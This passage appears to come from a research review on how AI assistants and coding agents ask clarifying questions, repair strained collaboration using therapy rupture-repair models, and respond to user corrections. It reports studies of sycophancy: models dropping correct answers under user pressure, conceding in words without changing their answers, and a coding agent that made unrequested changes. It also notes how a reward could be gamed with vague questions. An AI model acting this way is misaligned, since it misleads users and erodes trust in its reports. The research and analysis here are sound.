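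For each situation, the model proposes several questions, and training favours those that earn a higher reward than the group's average. The simulated customer reveals information only when a question is specific and relevant. If vague questions had also worked, the model could have earned high rewards by asking "Can you tell me more?" every time.

The trained model raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked 1.2 questions per task and added only 0.3 steps overall. An untrained model nearly five times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate slightly, to 23.0%. The trained model helped more on airline tasks (5.4 percentage points) than on retail tasks (1.4), although it was trained only on retail tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, so 5.4 points is fewer than three tasks per agent.

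Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding one of the agents for questions that another model judged to be good. Its success rate fell from 15.4% to 13.2%, whereas the information reward raised it to 17.8%. That was close to the limit for this agent, which succeeded only 18% of the time even with the customer's full instructions from the start. Asking questions therefore could not have prevented most of its failures.

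Training with this method requires the user's true goal. A test can specify that goal, but the log of a real session contains only what the user wrote.

### How simulated users differ from people

Both methods depend on simulated users, as do most of the experiments on when agents should ask. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench and compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. On a 0 to 100 similarity index that combines behaviour, task results and ratings of the agent, separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

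The simulators were wordier and more polite than people, and tended to give more details at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The same agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on as many as 77.8% with simulators.

These differences could lead research to underestimate or overestimate the value of clarifying questions. Questions look less useful than they are when a simulator volunteers every detail, because little is left to ask about, and more useful than they are when it answers every question promptly and correctly. Deng and colleagues' strict customer corrects the first problem but not the second, because it never tires of questions or misunderstands them as a busy shop owner might.

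τ-bench's automatic check for task success is also unreliable. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check were successful, and that 33% of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. A 3.7-point gain on that check may therefore mean a larger or smaller gain for customers.

The choice of simulator also affects an agent's measured success. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the user, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The average gap between results with simulated users and results with real users was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An agent trained with such a simulator could learn to ask questions that suit some users better than others.

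### Simulators built from real sessions

Two recent simulators use records of real coding sessions to narrow the gap. In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) based their simulated developers' habits on 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. For the 13,530 sessions that changed code, they labelled how the developer described the problem and its cause. Only 19% of these sessions opened with a clear description and a correct cause. Another 53% opened with a clear description but no suggested cause, and 23% with a vague description and no suggested cause.

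UserSWE separates what the simulated developer knows from how they say it. Each of its 72 bug-fixing tasks has a fixed pool of information, with a clear and a vague description of the symptom and a right and a wrong idea about the cause. For example, if exported dates come out a day early because the program converts the time zone twice, the developer might say that the dates are a day early or only that the export "looks off". They might correctly blame the time zone conversion or wrongly blame the template. The software sets in advance how the developer's manner will change from turn to turn, following the patterns in the real sessions, so every agent deals with the same simulated developer.

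Three of four agents did better when the developer was always clear and correct. On a score from 0 to 1 that rewards solving tasks in fewer turns, GPT-6-Astra rose from 0.580 to 0.656. The fourth, Kimi K3, did slightly worse, falling from 0.470 to 0.428.

In *UserSWE* (Wu et al.), the simulated developer always answers a direct question before raising anything else, which is convenient for research on asking but unrealistic. A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as only half a turn, so asking a question uses less of the agent's turn count than editing code. The paper reports 50 hours of human review to check that a user could plausibly write the simulated messages, but it does not compare them with what real developers wrote at the same point. The simulator therefore has realistic proportions of vague and mistaken users, but its individual replies have not been shown to be realistic.

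*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) makes that comparison. It builds each simulated user from one recorded session. Language models read the session and list what the user wanted, what would satisfy each wish, and what led the user to raise or drop it. In one session, a developer asked for a small explanatory hint only after a code review had suggested it, so the simulated developer asks for the hint only if the new agent's review also suggests one. After each of the agent's turns, the simulator checks which wishes the agent has met, decides what to raise next, and writes a message in the user's usual style.

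Another model rated how similar the simulated replies were to the real ones in 89 sessions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 53.2 for single replies and 44.9 when the simulator had to write three in a row, compared with 51.3 and 40.4 for the next-best simulator. A score of 100 is not a realistic target, because a real developer would not write the same reply twice either. But the lower score for three replies suggests that a simulated user becomes less like the real one over successive replies. In about half of the replays used for another test, the simulator asked for at least one thing that the real user never asked for.

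Kim and colleagues also asked 16 users of coding agents to judge simulations of themselves. The participants marked 49% of the replies as "Sounds like me", 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Some found their simulated selves too formal or too insistent.

A simulator built this way has the same gaps as the recording. It treats anything the user did not object to as accepted, so a misreading the user never noticed would become one of the simulated user's wishes. If the shop owner had thanked the agent and left before discovering the infinite scroll, the simulated owner would be content with it. The recording also contains no answers to questions the original agent never asked. If a new agent asks whether the bookkeeper needs to find old orders, the simulator can only guess, and the researchers would have to ask the owner.

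## Repairing the collaboration step by step

After two wrong versions of the order list, the shop owner's agent has to regain the owner's confidence as well as fix the code. The owner has started to check every changed line, and numbered pages might repair the list without restoring that confidence. Therapists face a similar choice between continuing the work and stopping to discuss what went wrong. The 3RS, the manual that lists the fourteen markers of strain, also lists ten strategies for repair.

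### Immediate and exploratory repair

*Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) quotes the manual's definitions of all ten. *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies four of them as immediate. In an immediate repair, the therapist addresses the strain through the task or the goal and then returns to the work.

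| Immediate strategy | What the therapist does | What the shop's agent might write |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify a misunderstanding | Corrects it and leaves it there | "I took 'pagination' to mean loading the list in portions. You want numbered pages." |
| Change the task or goal | Swaps the activity or its purpose for one the patient accepts | "I'll stop rewriting the whole page. I'll change only the list, and you can try it before I go on." |
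| Give the reason for a task | Explains why the task is worth doing | "I asked how many orders there are because jumping to page 900 could be slow." |
| Redirect or refocus | Brings the patient back to the work | "I'll look at the invoices next. Could you first open page 7 and tell me whether it loads?" |

In an exploratory repair, the therapist pauses the work to find out what the strain is about. The manual offers six strategies for this:

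- invite the patient to talk about their thoughts and feelings towards the therapist or the therapy
- acknowledge having contributed to the rupture
- disclose how the therapist is experiencing the conversation
- accept the patient's guardedness as understandable
- link the rupture to a pattern between patient and therapist
- link it to a pattern in the patient's other relationships

An agent can use some of these with little change. It can ask what was wrong with the last version, admit that it never checked which kind of pagination the owner meant, or agree that checking every line makes sense after two mistakes. If it keeps a record of earlier sessions, it can also point out that its changes have removed the search filters three times. But it has little to disclose about its own experience, and it should not speculate about the owner's other relationships.

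Chai and colleagues use immediate repair for small strains and exploratory repair for large ones. This is sensible, but little direct evidence supports any such rule. Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*, write that researchers lack precise evidence about which strategy works for which type of rupture. They also doubt that any one strategy would work for every therapist.

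For an assistant, it may matter more whether the user has already said what is wrong. "I meant numbered pages" gives the cause, so asking what the owner thought of the last version would waste time. If the user says only "Forget it", the cause is still unclear, and an agent that responds with more code may produce a third wrong version. An agent can also start with an immediate repair and explore only if that fails. According to research cited in *Designing Effective Conversational Repair Strategies for Chatbots* (Reinkemeier and Gnewuch, 2022), people do something similar in conversation, moving on to a more powerful method of repair when one fails.

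### How ALLY simulates a rupture

Chai and colleagues have turned these ideas into a procedure that a computer can run. Their system, ALLY, simulates single sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a counsellor leads a client through structured exercises such as examining the evidence for a painful thought. The language model GPT-6 Luna generates both the counsellor's and the client's words.

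Before the session, ALLY gives the client a fear about how other people will respond, along with three or four kinds of counsellor behaviour that could set it off. Each has a hurtful and a safe version, and the counsellor never sees the list. Marcus, for example, goes to the cinema alone and fears being asked to leave because of it. He expects a helper who asks about this fear to judge him for having no company. It hurts him if the counsellor presses for details after he hesitates, but not if the counsellor explains why details might help and lets him decide how much to say.

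The client is always in one of four hidden states: intact, micro, major or repairing. Each time the counsellor speaks, a model with access to the client's fears rates how much the remark hurt the client and how openly it addressed any existing strain. Fixed rules then determine the next state.

| Current state | What the counsellor does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Partly confirms the client's fear | Micro |
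| Intact | Clearly confirms it | Major |
| Micro | Hurts the client again | Major |
| Micro | Checks in briefly, makes a clear adjustment or removes the cause | Intact |
| Major | Openly addresses what happened, or changes the hurtful behaviour and at least briefly acknowledges the strain | Repairing |
| Repairing | Hurts the client again | Major |
| Repairing | Deals with the cause and gets through at least two turns without hurting the client | Intact |

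The counsellor can deal with the cause by dropping the hurtful behaviour or switching to its safe version. Alternatively, the counsellor can name what hurt and then treat the client in the opposite way to what the client feared. The client remembers which of these the counsellor did. After a major rupture, changing the behaviour only makes the client less sensitive to the same thing later in the session, whereas naming the hurt and disproving the fear removes the sensitivity.

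Under the rules, warmth, sympathy for the client's problem and a slower pace don't count as addressing a strain. Neither does justifying the earlier behaviour, as the coding agent on the meme page did.

### Noticing the strain and checking in

A separate model, the observer, has to infer the client's state from the intake form and the conversation, which are all a real counsellor could know. It reads the latest exchange and up to eight earlier ones. Before choosing a label, it has to quote the words that suggest strain, describe how they differ from the client's usual manner, and give the most plausible innocent explanation for them.

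Software then checks the label against these notes. If the quoted words don't appear in the client's latest reply, it lowers the label by one level. If the observer wrote that the innocent explanation fits, it changes the label to "intact". It also lowers a major rupture to "micro" if the client still gave the counsellor something useful, such as the example or rating the counsellor had asked for.

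This last test would suit an assistant well. If the agent asks whether page 7 loads and the owner snaps "yes, finally", the agent can carry on. If the owner writes only "whatever", the agent still doesn't know whether the page loads.

After a micro rupture, the counsellor adds a one-turn check-in. If the strain concerns the task, the counsellor asks how the exercise is going and offers to change it. If it concerns the goal, the counsellor asks whether this is what the client wants to work on. If it concerns the bond, the counsellor says what they noticed and asks how their last words came across. The counsellor must then take the client's answer at face value and act on it. They don't check in again for the next two turns unless they cause a new strain. An assistant needs a similar limit, because a user who has just said everything is fine won't want to be asked again.

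### Four goals for a larger repair

After a major rupture, the counsellor pauses the exercise and works through four repair goals. To meet each goal, the client must say something in their own words, so "okay" or "it's fine" is never enough. The last column shows the goals adapted to the pagination session.

| Repair goal | What the counsellor does | What the client has to say | What the shop's agent might do |
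|---|---|---|---|
| Attend | Stops the task and mentions the change in the client | Something about how the last exchange felt | Stop editing and ask what is wrong with this version |
| Explore | Helps the client describe what hurt | What bothered them | Find out whether the problem is the scrolling, the missing filters or the unrequested changes |
| Contribution | Admits a specific part in it and checks that the client agrees | What they disliked or want instead, or the worry behind a complaint | Say that it chose scrolling without asking, and check that this is what the owner objects to |
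| Task | Agrees with the client on how to continue | How they want to go on | Offer to show a sketch before it changes any code |

Each goal has a limit of one to four turns. If the client says nothing is wrong and goes back to the work, the counsellor resumes the old plan.

One complete session shows how the parts work together. Laura, a daycare worker, forgot to bring a film she had promised the children and now thinks she is the worst instructor ever. She fears that anyone she asks for help will try to improve her work instead of helping with her self-criticism. The counsellor plans an exercise in which Laura will rate her performance on a scale instead of judging herself as simply good or bad.

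To set up the scale, the counsellor asks which part of the job she would like to look at, such as planning activities. "I don't know. Maybe planning activities," she replies. Her hidden state is now micro, but the observer detects no rupture. The counsellor asks what good planning looks like, and she answers, "I don't know. Never mind. I'm probably just bad at this anyway." This time the observer detects a major rupture.

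The counsellor mentions that Laura has stepped back and asks how the question felt. Laura says the conversation had moved from how hard she is on herself to how to do her job better. Because she has named the cause, the counsellor can skip the second goal. The counsellor admits steering her towards planning, and Laura says she wants help with how one mistake becomes a judgment of herself. The counsellor offers several ways to continue. Laura chooses to go back slowly to the day of the forgotten film and asks the counsellor to check with her before changing direction.

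### Changing the rest of the plan

ALLY then records what it has learned about the client, including two kinds of boundary. A task boundary rules out an activity, as when Laura refuses to work on her planning. A manner boundary restricts how the counsellor does something, as when she asks the counsellor to check with her before changing direction. Another model uses these notes to revise the remaining plan. It can rewrite up to four goals, but it can replace the main exercise only if the client has refused an activity.

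Laura's counsellor kept the scale but changed what it measured. One end became the forgotten film and the other became "I'm the worst instructor there", so the exercise now dealt with the leap from one to the other. By the end of the session she could see that leap more clearly, but the judgment still felt true. The repair let them resume the work, but it didn't solve the problem that brought her to therapy.

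The shop's agent could use the same distinction. "Don't touch the database" is a task boundary, and "show me before you change anything" is a manner boundary. Without a written record, the agent might take either instruction to apply only to a single edit. ALLY's counsellor sees the record at every later turn. This resembles repeating a user's earlier instructions, which helped somewhat in Laban and colleagues' experiments.

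In another respect, ALLY's repair is too narrow for a coding agent, because the model that revises the plan can't alter completed goals. That restriction makes sense in a conversation, where nobody can undo what has already been said, but the coding agent's mistake is mostly in work it has already finished. The agent has to remove the scrolling code, find anything else it built on the same assumption, and tell the owner what it changed.

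### How well the loop worked

Chai and colleagues generated 228 sessions, which contained 176 ruptures.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Micro ruptures the observer detected within two turns | 95 of 117 (81.2%) |
| Major ruptures it detected within two turns | 57 of 59 (96.6%) |
| False alarms when there was no rupture | 29 of 5,635 (0.5%) |
| Major ruptures the counsellor resolved | 55 of 57 (96.5%) |
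| Sessions that completed their plan | 223 of 228 (97.8%) |

Clients set 75 manner boundaries and only 17 task boundaries, and the counsellor had to replace the main exercise in just seven sessions. Most repairs therefore changed how the counsellor worked and kept the main exercise. Repairs were also slow, taking 6.6 turns on average. A therapy client may value that conversation, but a shop owner who wants page numbers would probably leave before the repair was finished.

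The observer detected 152 ruptures and raised 29 false alarms, which is very few given that a rupture began in only about 3% of exchanges. In UXBench, the test based on real users' reactions, Claude Opus 4.7 raised false alarms on 10.9% of good replies. The tasks differ, and the simulated clients also made detection easier for the observer.

They did so because the client and the observer follow matching instructions. The client must withhold whatever the counsellor asks for in a major rupture and answer less fully in a micro rupture, and the observer uses the same difference to tell the two apart. The detection rates therefore partly measure whether one copy of GPT-6 Luna can recognise behaviour that another copy was told to perform. Chai and colleagues warn against applying these rates to real counselling, since real clients may show strain more subtly or hide it.

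The repair rate has a similar problem. The client's instructions for a major rupture include "Keep this up until the counselor openly addresses what happened between you". Once the counsellor does so, the client has to start opening up, so a counsellor who follows the four goals is very likely to succeed. The simulation can't test whether real people respond this way, or whether they would be just as happy if the counsellor quietly corrected the mistake and moved on, which many users of coding agents might prefer.

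Simulated clients also can't leave, because a session ends only when the plan is complete, the turns run out or a safety check stops it. Real users often leave, and the walkaway was the most common type of invisible failure in Potts and Sudhof's study. Chai and colleagues suggest adding clients who resist repair. Clients who lose patience with repair and leave would be just as useful for testing an assistant.

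To check how much each part of the loop contributes, the researchers removed parts of it and had GPT-6 Luna rate the counsellor from 0 to 6. Across 100 client profiles, the average was 4.84 with the full loop, 4.66 without plan revision and 4.22 without repair. Removing repair was likely to lower the score regardless of how good the repairs were, because a client in a major rupture withholds answers until the counsellor addresses it.

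Twenty licensed therapists gave more reserved ratings. They read 20 episodes, and five therapists rated each one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "moderately appropriate" and 4 meant "appropriate". The average scores were 3.72 for the plausibility of the client's initial reaction, 3.52 for the counsellor's repair plan, 3.54 for its responses during the repair, and 3.63 for the appropriateness of the revised session plan. The therapists therefore found the repairs respectable but not outstanding. All 20 episodes had gone through rupture, repair and replanning, so the ratings don't cover ruptures that the observer missed.

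### Models compared with mental health experts

Lee and colleagues tested recognition and repair separately. They wrote 21 short conversations between a chatbot and a user, each containing one or two of the 3RS markers. They recruited 22 experts, a mix of psychologists, counsellors, social workers and doctoral students. Each expert read seven of the conversations, named the type of rupture, described how they would repair it, and rated three repairs written by ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.

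The models matched the intended labels far more often than the experts did. Gemini named the exact marker in all 21 conversations, Claude in 20 and ChatGPT in 19. The experts named the exact marker in 55.8% of their answers and got at least the broader category right, out of six, in 73.4%.

This is weak evidence that models understand ruptures better than experts do. The researchers adapted the conversations from the 3RS manual, took the correct labels from the same system, and put the manual's definition of every marker into the models' instructions. A model could therefore do well by matching phrases in the conversation to phrases in the definitions, and the models' explanations often quoted the user in this way.

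Experts who knew the 3RS at least moderately well chose the right category 80.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the other experts. Years of clinical experience made no clear difference. Someone can be good at noticing that a client is pulling away without knowing that the manual calls it "avoidant storytelling".

Some of the labels are also debatable. All seven experts who read a conversation written to show defensiveness saw minimal response instead, so the conversation may not show what its writers intended. Another expert hesitated over a user's short answers because that user might always write that way. The scoring gave no credit for such doubts, but an assistant should have them too when a new user replies "ok".

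A fairer test would use real conversations that trained observers had labelled independently, and would give experts and models the same definitions. The models might still do better. Applying written definitions consistently is useful in itself, and Lee and colleagues suggest using this ability in a separate module that checks the whole conversation for ruptures.

#### How experts rated the models' repairs

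The experts gave the models' repairs an average of 2.99 out of 5 for effectiveness. Claude averaged 3.14, Gemini 2.95 and ChatGPT 2.88, but the overall difference between the models could be due to chance. Several experts thought the replies were reasonable first moves. The most common complaint was that the models offered solutions too soon. Experts also objected when a model told users what they were feeling instead of asking, or kept pushing an exercise after the user had shown they wanted to talk about something else.

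It is hard to judge 2.99 because nobody rated repairs written by people. The experts had described their own repairs for the same conversations, but the researchers only sorted those into the manual's ten strategies. If other experts had rated human and model replies without knowing who wrote them, the human replies might have averaged 4, or 3. The raters also knew that the replies came from AI, and 8 of the 22 had a negative view of using it in mental health counselling.

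The instructions also limited the models to one strategy and a one-sentence reply, whereas the experts could describe several steps. It is hard to acknowledge a feeling, explore it and agree on a new plan in one sentence, so the instructions may explain some of the complaints about shallow or hurried replies.

The same limit affects Lee and colleagues' finding that models rely on a narrow set of strategies. ChatGPT chose to validate the user's guardedness in 10 of 21 conversations, and Gemini chose to change the task or goal in 11, while the experts together used all ten. But 22 people who can each name several strategies will naturally cover more of the list than a model that has to pick one.

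The therapists gave ALLY's repairs somewhat higher scores, but the two sets of ratings aren't comparable because Chai and colleagues asked how appropriate a repair was over several turns, while Lee and colleagues asked how effective a single reply would be. Chai and colleagues also didn't have therapists rate human repairs for comparison.

The experts' main complaint, that solutions come too quickly, also needs adjusting for a coding agent. A quick solution may make a user in distress feel dismissed, but the shop owner came for one. The agent is too quick only if it starts coding before it knows what the owner is unhappy about. If the owner writes "this is useless" and the agent immediately makes the scrolling smoother, it makes the same mistake as a chatbot that offers a breathing exercise before asking what happened.

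### Sharing the repair with the customer

Customer service chatbots provide evidence from real users, although their breakdowns are simpler. A traditional chatbot compares each message with a list of requests it can handle and breaks down when it finds no match. Reinkemeier and Gnewuch studied 21,736 messages to a large insurance company's chatbots and found that 5,668 of them, about a quarter, led to a breakdown.

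Many chatbots respond to a breakdown by apologising and asking the customer to try again. The customer then has to guess what the chatbot failed to understand, and Reinkemeier and Gnewuch cite research showing that this response can make people more frustrated. Like Clark and Brennan, they consider the combined effort of both speakers. A listener who says "huh?" saves their own effort but may force the speaker to repeat everything. Asking for the one missing piece takes the listener slightly more effort but saves the speaker much more.

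A chatbot has to identify why it failed before it can ask for the missing information. Reinkemeier and Gnewuch therefore grouped the 5,668 messages into four types of breakdown and built a program that classifies new messages by type. They planned to write a repair message for each type and test these on customers.

The field experiment followed in *Overcoming Breakdowns in Customer–Chatbot Interaction* (*MIS Quarterly*, 2026). According to the University of Passau's *New Publication in MISQ on the Design of Chatbot Interactions*, Gnewuch and Reinkemeier ran it on the customer service chatbot of a major insurance company. The results suggest that when customers and the chatbot worked on repairs together, they resolved more breakdowns and reduced the harm breakdowns did to customer outcomes. Because the experiment was randomised and involved real customers, it is better evidence that a repair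 strategy works than ALLY's simulated sessions or Lee and colleagues' written scenarios.

The result applies most directly to breakdowns that the program detects. A chatbot that can't match a user's message to any request it handles can start the repair at once. An assistant built on a language model nearly always finds some plausible reading, as the shop's agent did with "pagination". Lee and colleagues point out that the resulting mismatch looks like a fluent answer instead of a stalled conversation. Such an assistant can help with the repair only after it or the user notices the problem.

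Each side can then contribute what the other lacks. Suppose the owner complains that the link to page 7 keeps showing different orders. The agent could explain that new orders push the old ones onto later pages, and ask whether the bookkeeper looks for orders by date or by customer name. The agent can find the cause in the code, but it needs the owner to tell it how the bookkeeper searches. Asking only "Could you explain what you mean?" would leave all the work to the owner, and with an immediate rewrite the agent would have to guess.

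## Answering a user's correction

The shop's agent has now built numbered pages and warned the owner that jumping to page 900 could be slow. The owner replies that each page should show 50 orders instead of 20, and that there can't be a page 900 because the shop has only had a few hundred orders. The agent should simply accept the new page length, since only the owner knows how many orders they want to see at once. But the number of orders is a fact about the database. The agent counted 60,000, but the owner has run the shop for years, and either of them may be wrong.

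### Wishes and facts

Users don't need evidence when they correct the assistant about what they want. The assistant can point out that longer pages load more slowly, but a website's owner may still prefer them.

Such a correction doesn't necessarily mean the earlier work was faulty. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected critical feedback from real conversations and had a language model judge whether each piece would apply to anyone who asked the same question. The model judged that only 47.9% would. In one of the other cases, a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. There was nothing wrong with the recipe, so an assistant that apologised and started looking for a mistake would have misread the message.

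Many corrections contain both a factual claim and a request. "You've deleted the filters again" is a claim about the code, which the assistant can check, and a request to have the filters back. If the filters are still there but hidden behind a menu, the user was wrong about the code but still wants to see them.

### How much an objection should count

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of a factual answer, and the user objects to 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 such answers, 100 are wrong, and the user objects to 80 of them. The user also objects to 90 of the 900 right answers. So 80 of the 170 objections, about 47%, are to wrong answers.

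The objection has raised the chance that the agent is wrong from 10% to 47%. That is far too high for the agent to insist on its answer, but not high enough to justify giving in. The owner's answer is less than 47% likely to be right, because the agent and the owner can both be wrong. If the owner is right in three quarters of the cases where the agent is wrong, the owner's answer is right 35% of the time and the agent's 53%.

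The agent should therefore check its original answer. If a test that is right 95% of the time confirms the answer, the chance of an error falls to about 4%. If the test contradicts the answer, the chance rises to about 94%. These figures assume that the test isn't affected by the mistake behind the original answer, so a fresh count on the database is a better test than rereading the conversation.

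In the shop's case, the agent might count the orders by year and show the owner the result. The owner may then recognise nearly all of them as test orders from an old system. Both sides were partly right, and the owner now wants the test orders hidden. The agent would not have learned this if it had insisted on 60,000 or agreed that there were only a few hundred.

How much an objection should count depends on who makes it. In every row below, the agent starts out 90% sure.

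| User | Objects to wrong answers | Objects to right answers | Chance of error after an objection | Chance of error after no objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop owner | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| Someone who questions everything | 80% | 40% | 18% | 4% |
| An expert on the subject | 80% | 2% | 82% | 2% |
| Someone who seldom speaks up | 40% | 5% | 47% | 7% |

According to research Abbaschian cites, people start fewer repairs when they know they are talking to a machine, so the last row may describe many users of assistants. If they hold back equally whether the agent is right or wrong, an objection is still just as strong evidence of an error, but silence is weaker evidence that the answer was right.

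When an owner repeats an objection, the repetition should count for very little, because an owner who misremembers the number of orders will misremember it just as firmly the second time. If the agent treated the repetition as new and independent evidence, its estimate of the chance that it made an error would rise from 47% to 88%. A new reason, such as an invoice that contradicts the agent's count, should count for more.

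### How models respond to a challenge

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with this kind of calculation. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received another, fictitious model's answer and supposed accuracy.

Opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice had almost exactly the right effect. A model that is 90% sure of its answer should still be 79% sure after an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, so it should keep its answer. Gemma usually switched unless it was at least 96% sure.

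These results come from trials in which Gemma could not see its first answer. When the answer was visible, Gemma still gave opposing advice about twice the proper weight, but seeing the answer also made it more confident. It changed its mind 39% of the time after opposing advice, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. In a chat the earlier answer is always visible, so the two errors partly cancel out. But a model with both errors can still keep a wrong answer because it is already in the transcript and drop a right one because somebody objected. The models in this experiment are now old, and they may respond differently to a user than to another model.

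#### Stubborn and pliable models

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models 2,511 solvable maths problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones, such as one in which Faye lays out 16 rows with −6 crayons in each. A model starts a repair when it says that the problem doesn't make sense. The models did this suitably for between 18% and 45% of the unsolvable problems, and all five gave a number for more than half of them. In 42% (Phi-4) to 70% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of these wrong answers, the model still mentioned that something was odd, although the program that counted the mentions was only 75% accurate.

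The researchers then challenged every answer in three ways, asking "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer included, or "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was not the answer to any solvable problem. The table shows the results for the solvable problems, with ranges across the three challenges.

| Model | Right answers it kept | Wrong answers it corrected |
|---|---|---|
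| GPT-4o | 99% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | Up to 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 57–69% | 62–70% |

No model did well at both keeping its right answers and correcting its mistakes. GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept nearly all their answers, including most of their mistakes, whereas the DeepSeek model corrected most of its mistakes but also dropped 31% to 43% of its right answers. Because it had started with far more right answers than mistakes, the challenges made it much less accurate overall. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the drop. The rates in the table imply that accuracy fell from 95% to about 62%, but an appendix gives the final figure as 37%.

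The correction rates for the best models are uncertain because those models made few mistakes. Claude got only about 50 solvable problems wrong, so its correction rate of 12% to 24% means roughly 6 to 12 corrections.

Claude, which Lachenmaier and colleagues describe as a second-guesser, wavered mainly on problems without an answer. On solvable problems it was nearly as steady as GPT-4o. When the user only asked whether it was sure, Claude corrected 34% to 46% of its wrong answers to the unsolvable problems. When the user suggested the answer 36, it corrected 13% and often switched to a new wrong answer. In all, it answered 36 to unsolvable problems 1,127 times. A specific suggestion gives a model something to agree with, so an assistant should work out the answer again before comparing it with the user's.

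#### Why models give way

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model abandons a right answer, or endorses a user's view, because the user pushes. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models with reasoning switched off. A scripted user asked a question and then pushed a particular answer for three turns. How often the models adopted that answer depended mostly on how hard it was to check. They adopted 1.3% of false claims about well-established facts. On logic puzzles, they adopted 6.4% of wrong answers that a single clue could refute and 48.0% of those that took 12 or 16 clues to refute.

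The models seem to give in more often because they don't know the answer than because they want to flatter the user. On the harder puzzles, they gave in during 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% when they couldn't. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, also attempted the reasoning problems with maximum reasoning, and neither adopted any wrong answers. Claude reached its length limit on some of the largest problems, so the data exclude some of the hardest ones.

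*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) is less reassuring. It reports that a GPT model gave up answers it knew in 17% to 19% of trials, and a Llama model in 23% to 32%. Llama deferred without knowing the answer in another 41% to 42%. The two studies used different models, languages and questions, any of which could explain the gap in their results.

In Yang and colleagues' test, emotional appeals and false arguments were no more effective than plain repetition at changing the models' answers, and 84% of the concessions that lasted to the end began with the user's first push. On questions with a known solution, the user pushed only wrong answers, so a model that never changed its mind would have had a perfect score. Such a test can't show whether a model accepts sound corrections.

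The models endorsed the user's position most often on personal choices, in 77.0% of conversations. The rate ranged from 38.6% for Grok 4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. A user has the authority to make such a choice, but the assistant doesn't have to call it a good one. The shop owner can likewise insist on 5,000 orders per page without the agent agreeing that the page will load quickly.

#### Room to check

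An assistant needs room to reason in order to check a disputed answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and responded to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens in reply, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points under the lower limit, a change that could be due to chance, and rose by 5.7 points under the higher one.

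Challenging a model's answers changes its accuracy by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, where *a* is the share of answers that were right to begin with, *c* is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. A model that starts at 90% accuracy therefore improves only if it corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it abandons right ones.

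That demanding standard applies to a user who challenges every answer, as Lee's did. The shop owner, by contrast, is eight times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. Only 53% of the answers they challenge are right, so reconsidering helps if *c* is more than about 1.1 times *k*. A model that does badly when a test challenges every answer could still benefit from a reasonably careful user's objections.

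It is hard to stop a model from abandoning right answers without also making it less likely to correct wrong ones. Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activity until it no longer abandoned any right answers, but its correction rate fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. An instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect. However, Lee tested the adjustment without giving the model any room to reason. *SPINE* (2026) found that models that better resisted pressure over many turns were also more likely to return to the right position after giving way.

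A model can also concede in words without changing its answer. OLMo-2 7B opened about 80% of its long replies with concessions such as "You're right", but abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers. Similarly, a coding agent could agree that the filters should come back but leave the code as it was.

### What to say after a failure

Once a check shows that the assistant was wrong, the assistant has to tell the user. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) had people build LEGO cars with guidance from a chat assistant based on a language model. They compared several ways of communicating the assistant's failures against a condition with no repair, and also varied when the repair came. People trusted the assistant significantly more when it actively communicated its mistakes. Early repair tended to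 work better, but communicating the failure helped whatever the timing.

Earlier research on robots also supports speaking up promptly. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites an experiment in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building during a simulated emergency if the robot had tried to repair their trust after a mistake instead of during the mistake. The shop's agent should therefore report that its change has broken the filters as soon as it finds out, even if the owner hasn't noticed. Someone building a LEGO car can see that a brick doesn't fit, but an owner who can't read code depends on the agent to point out faults.

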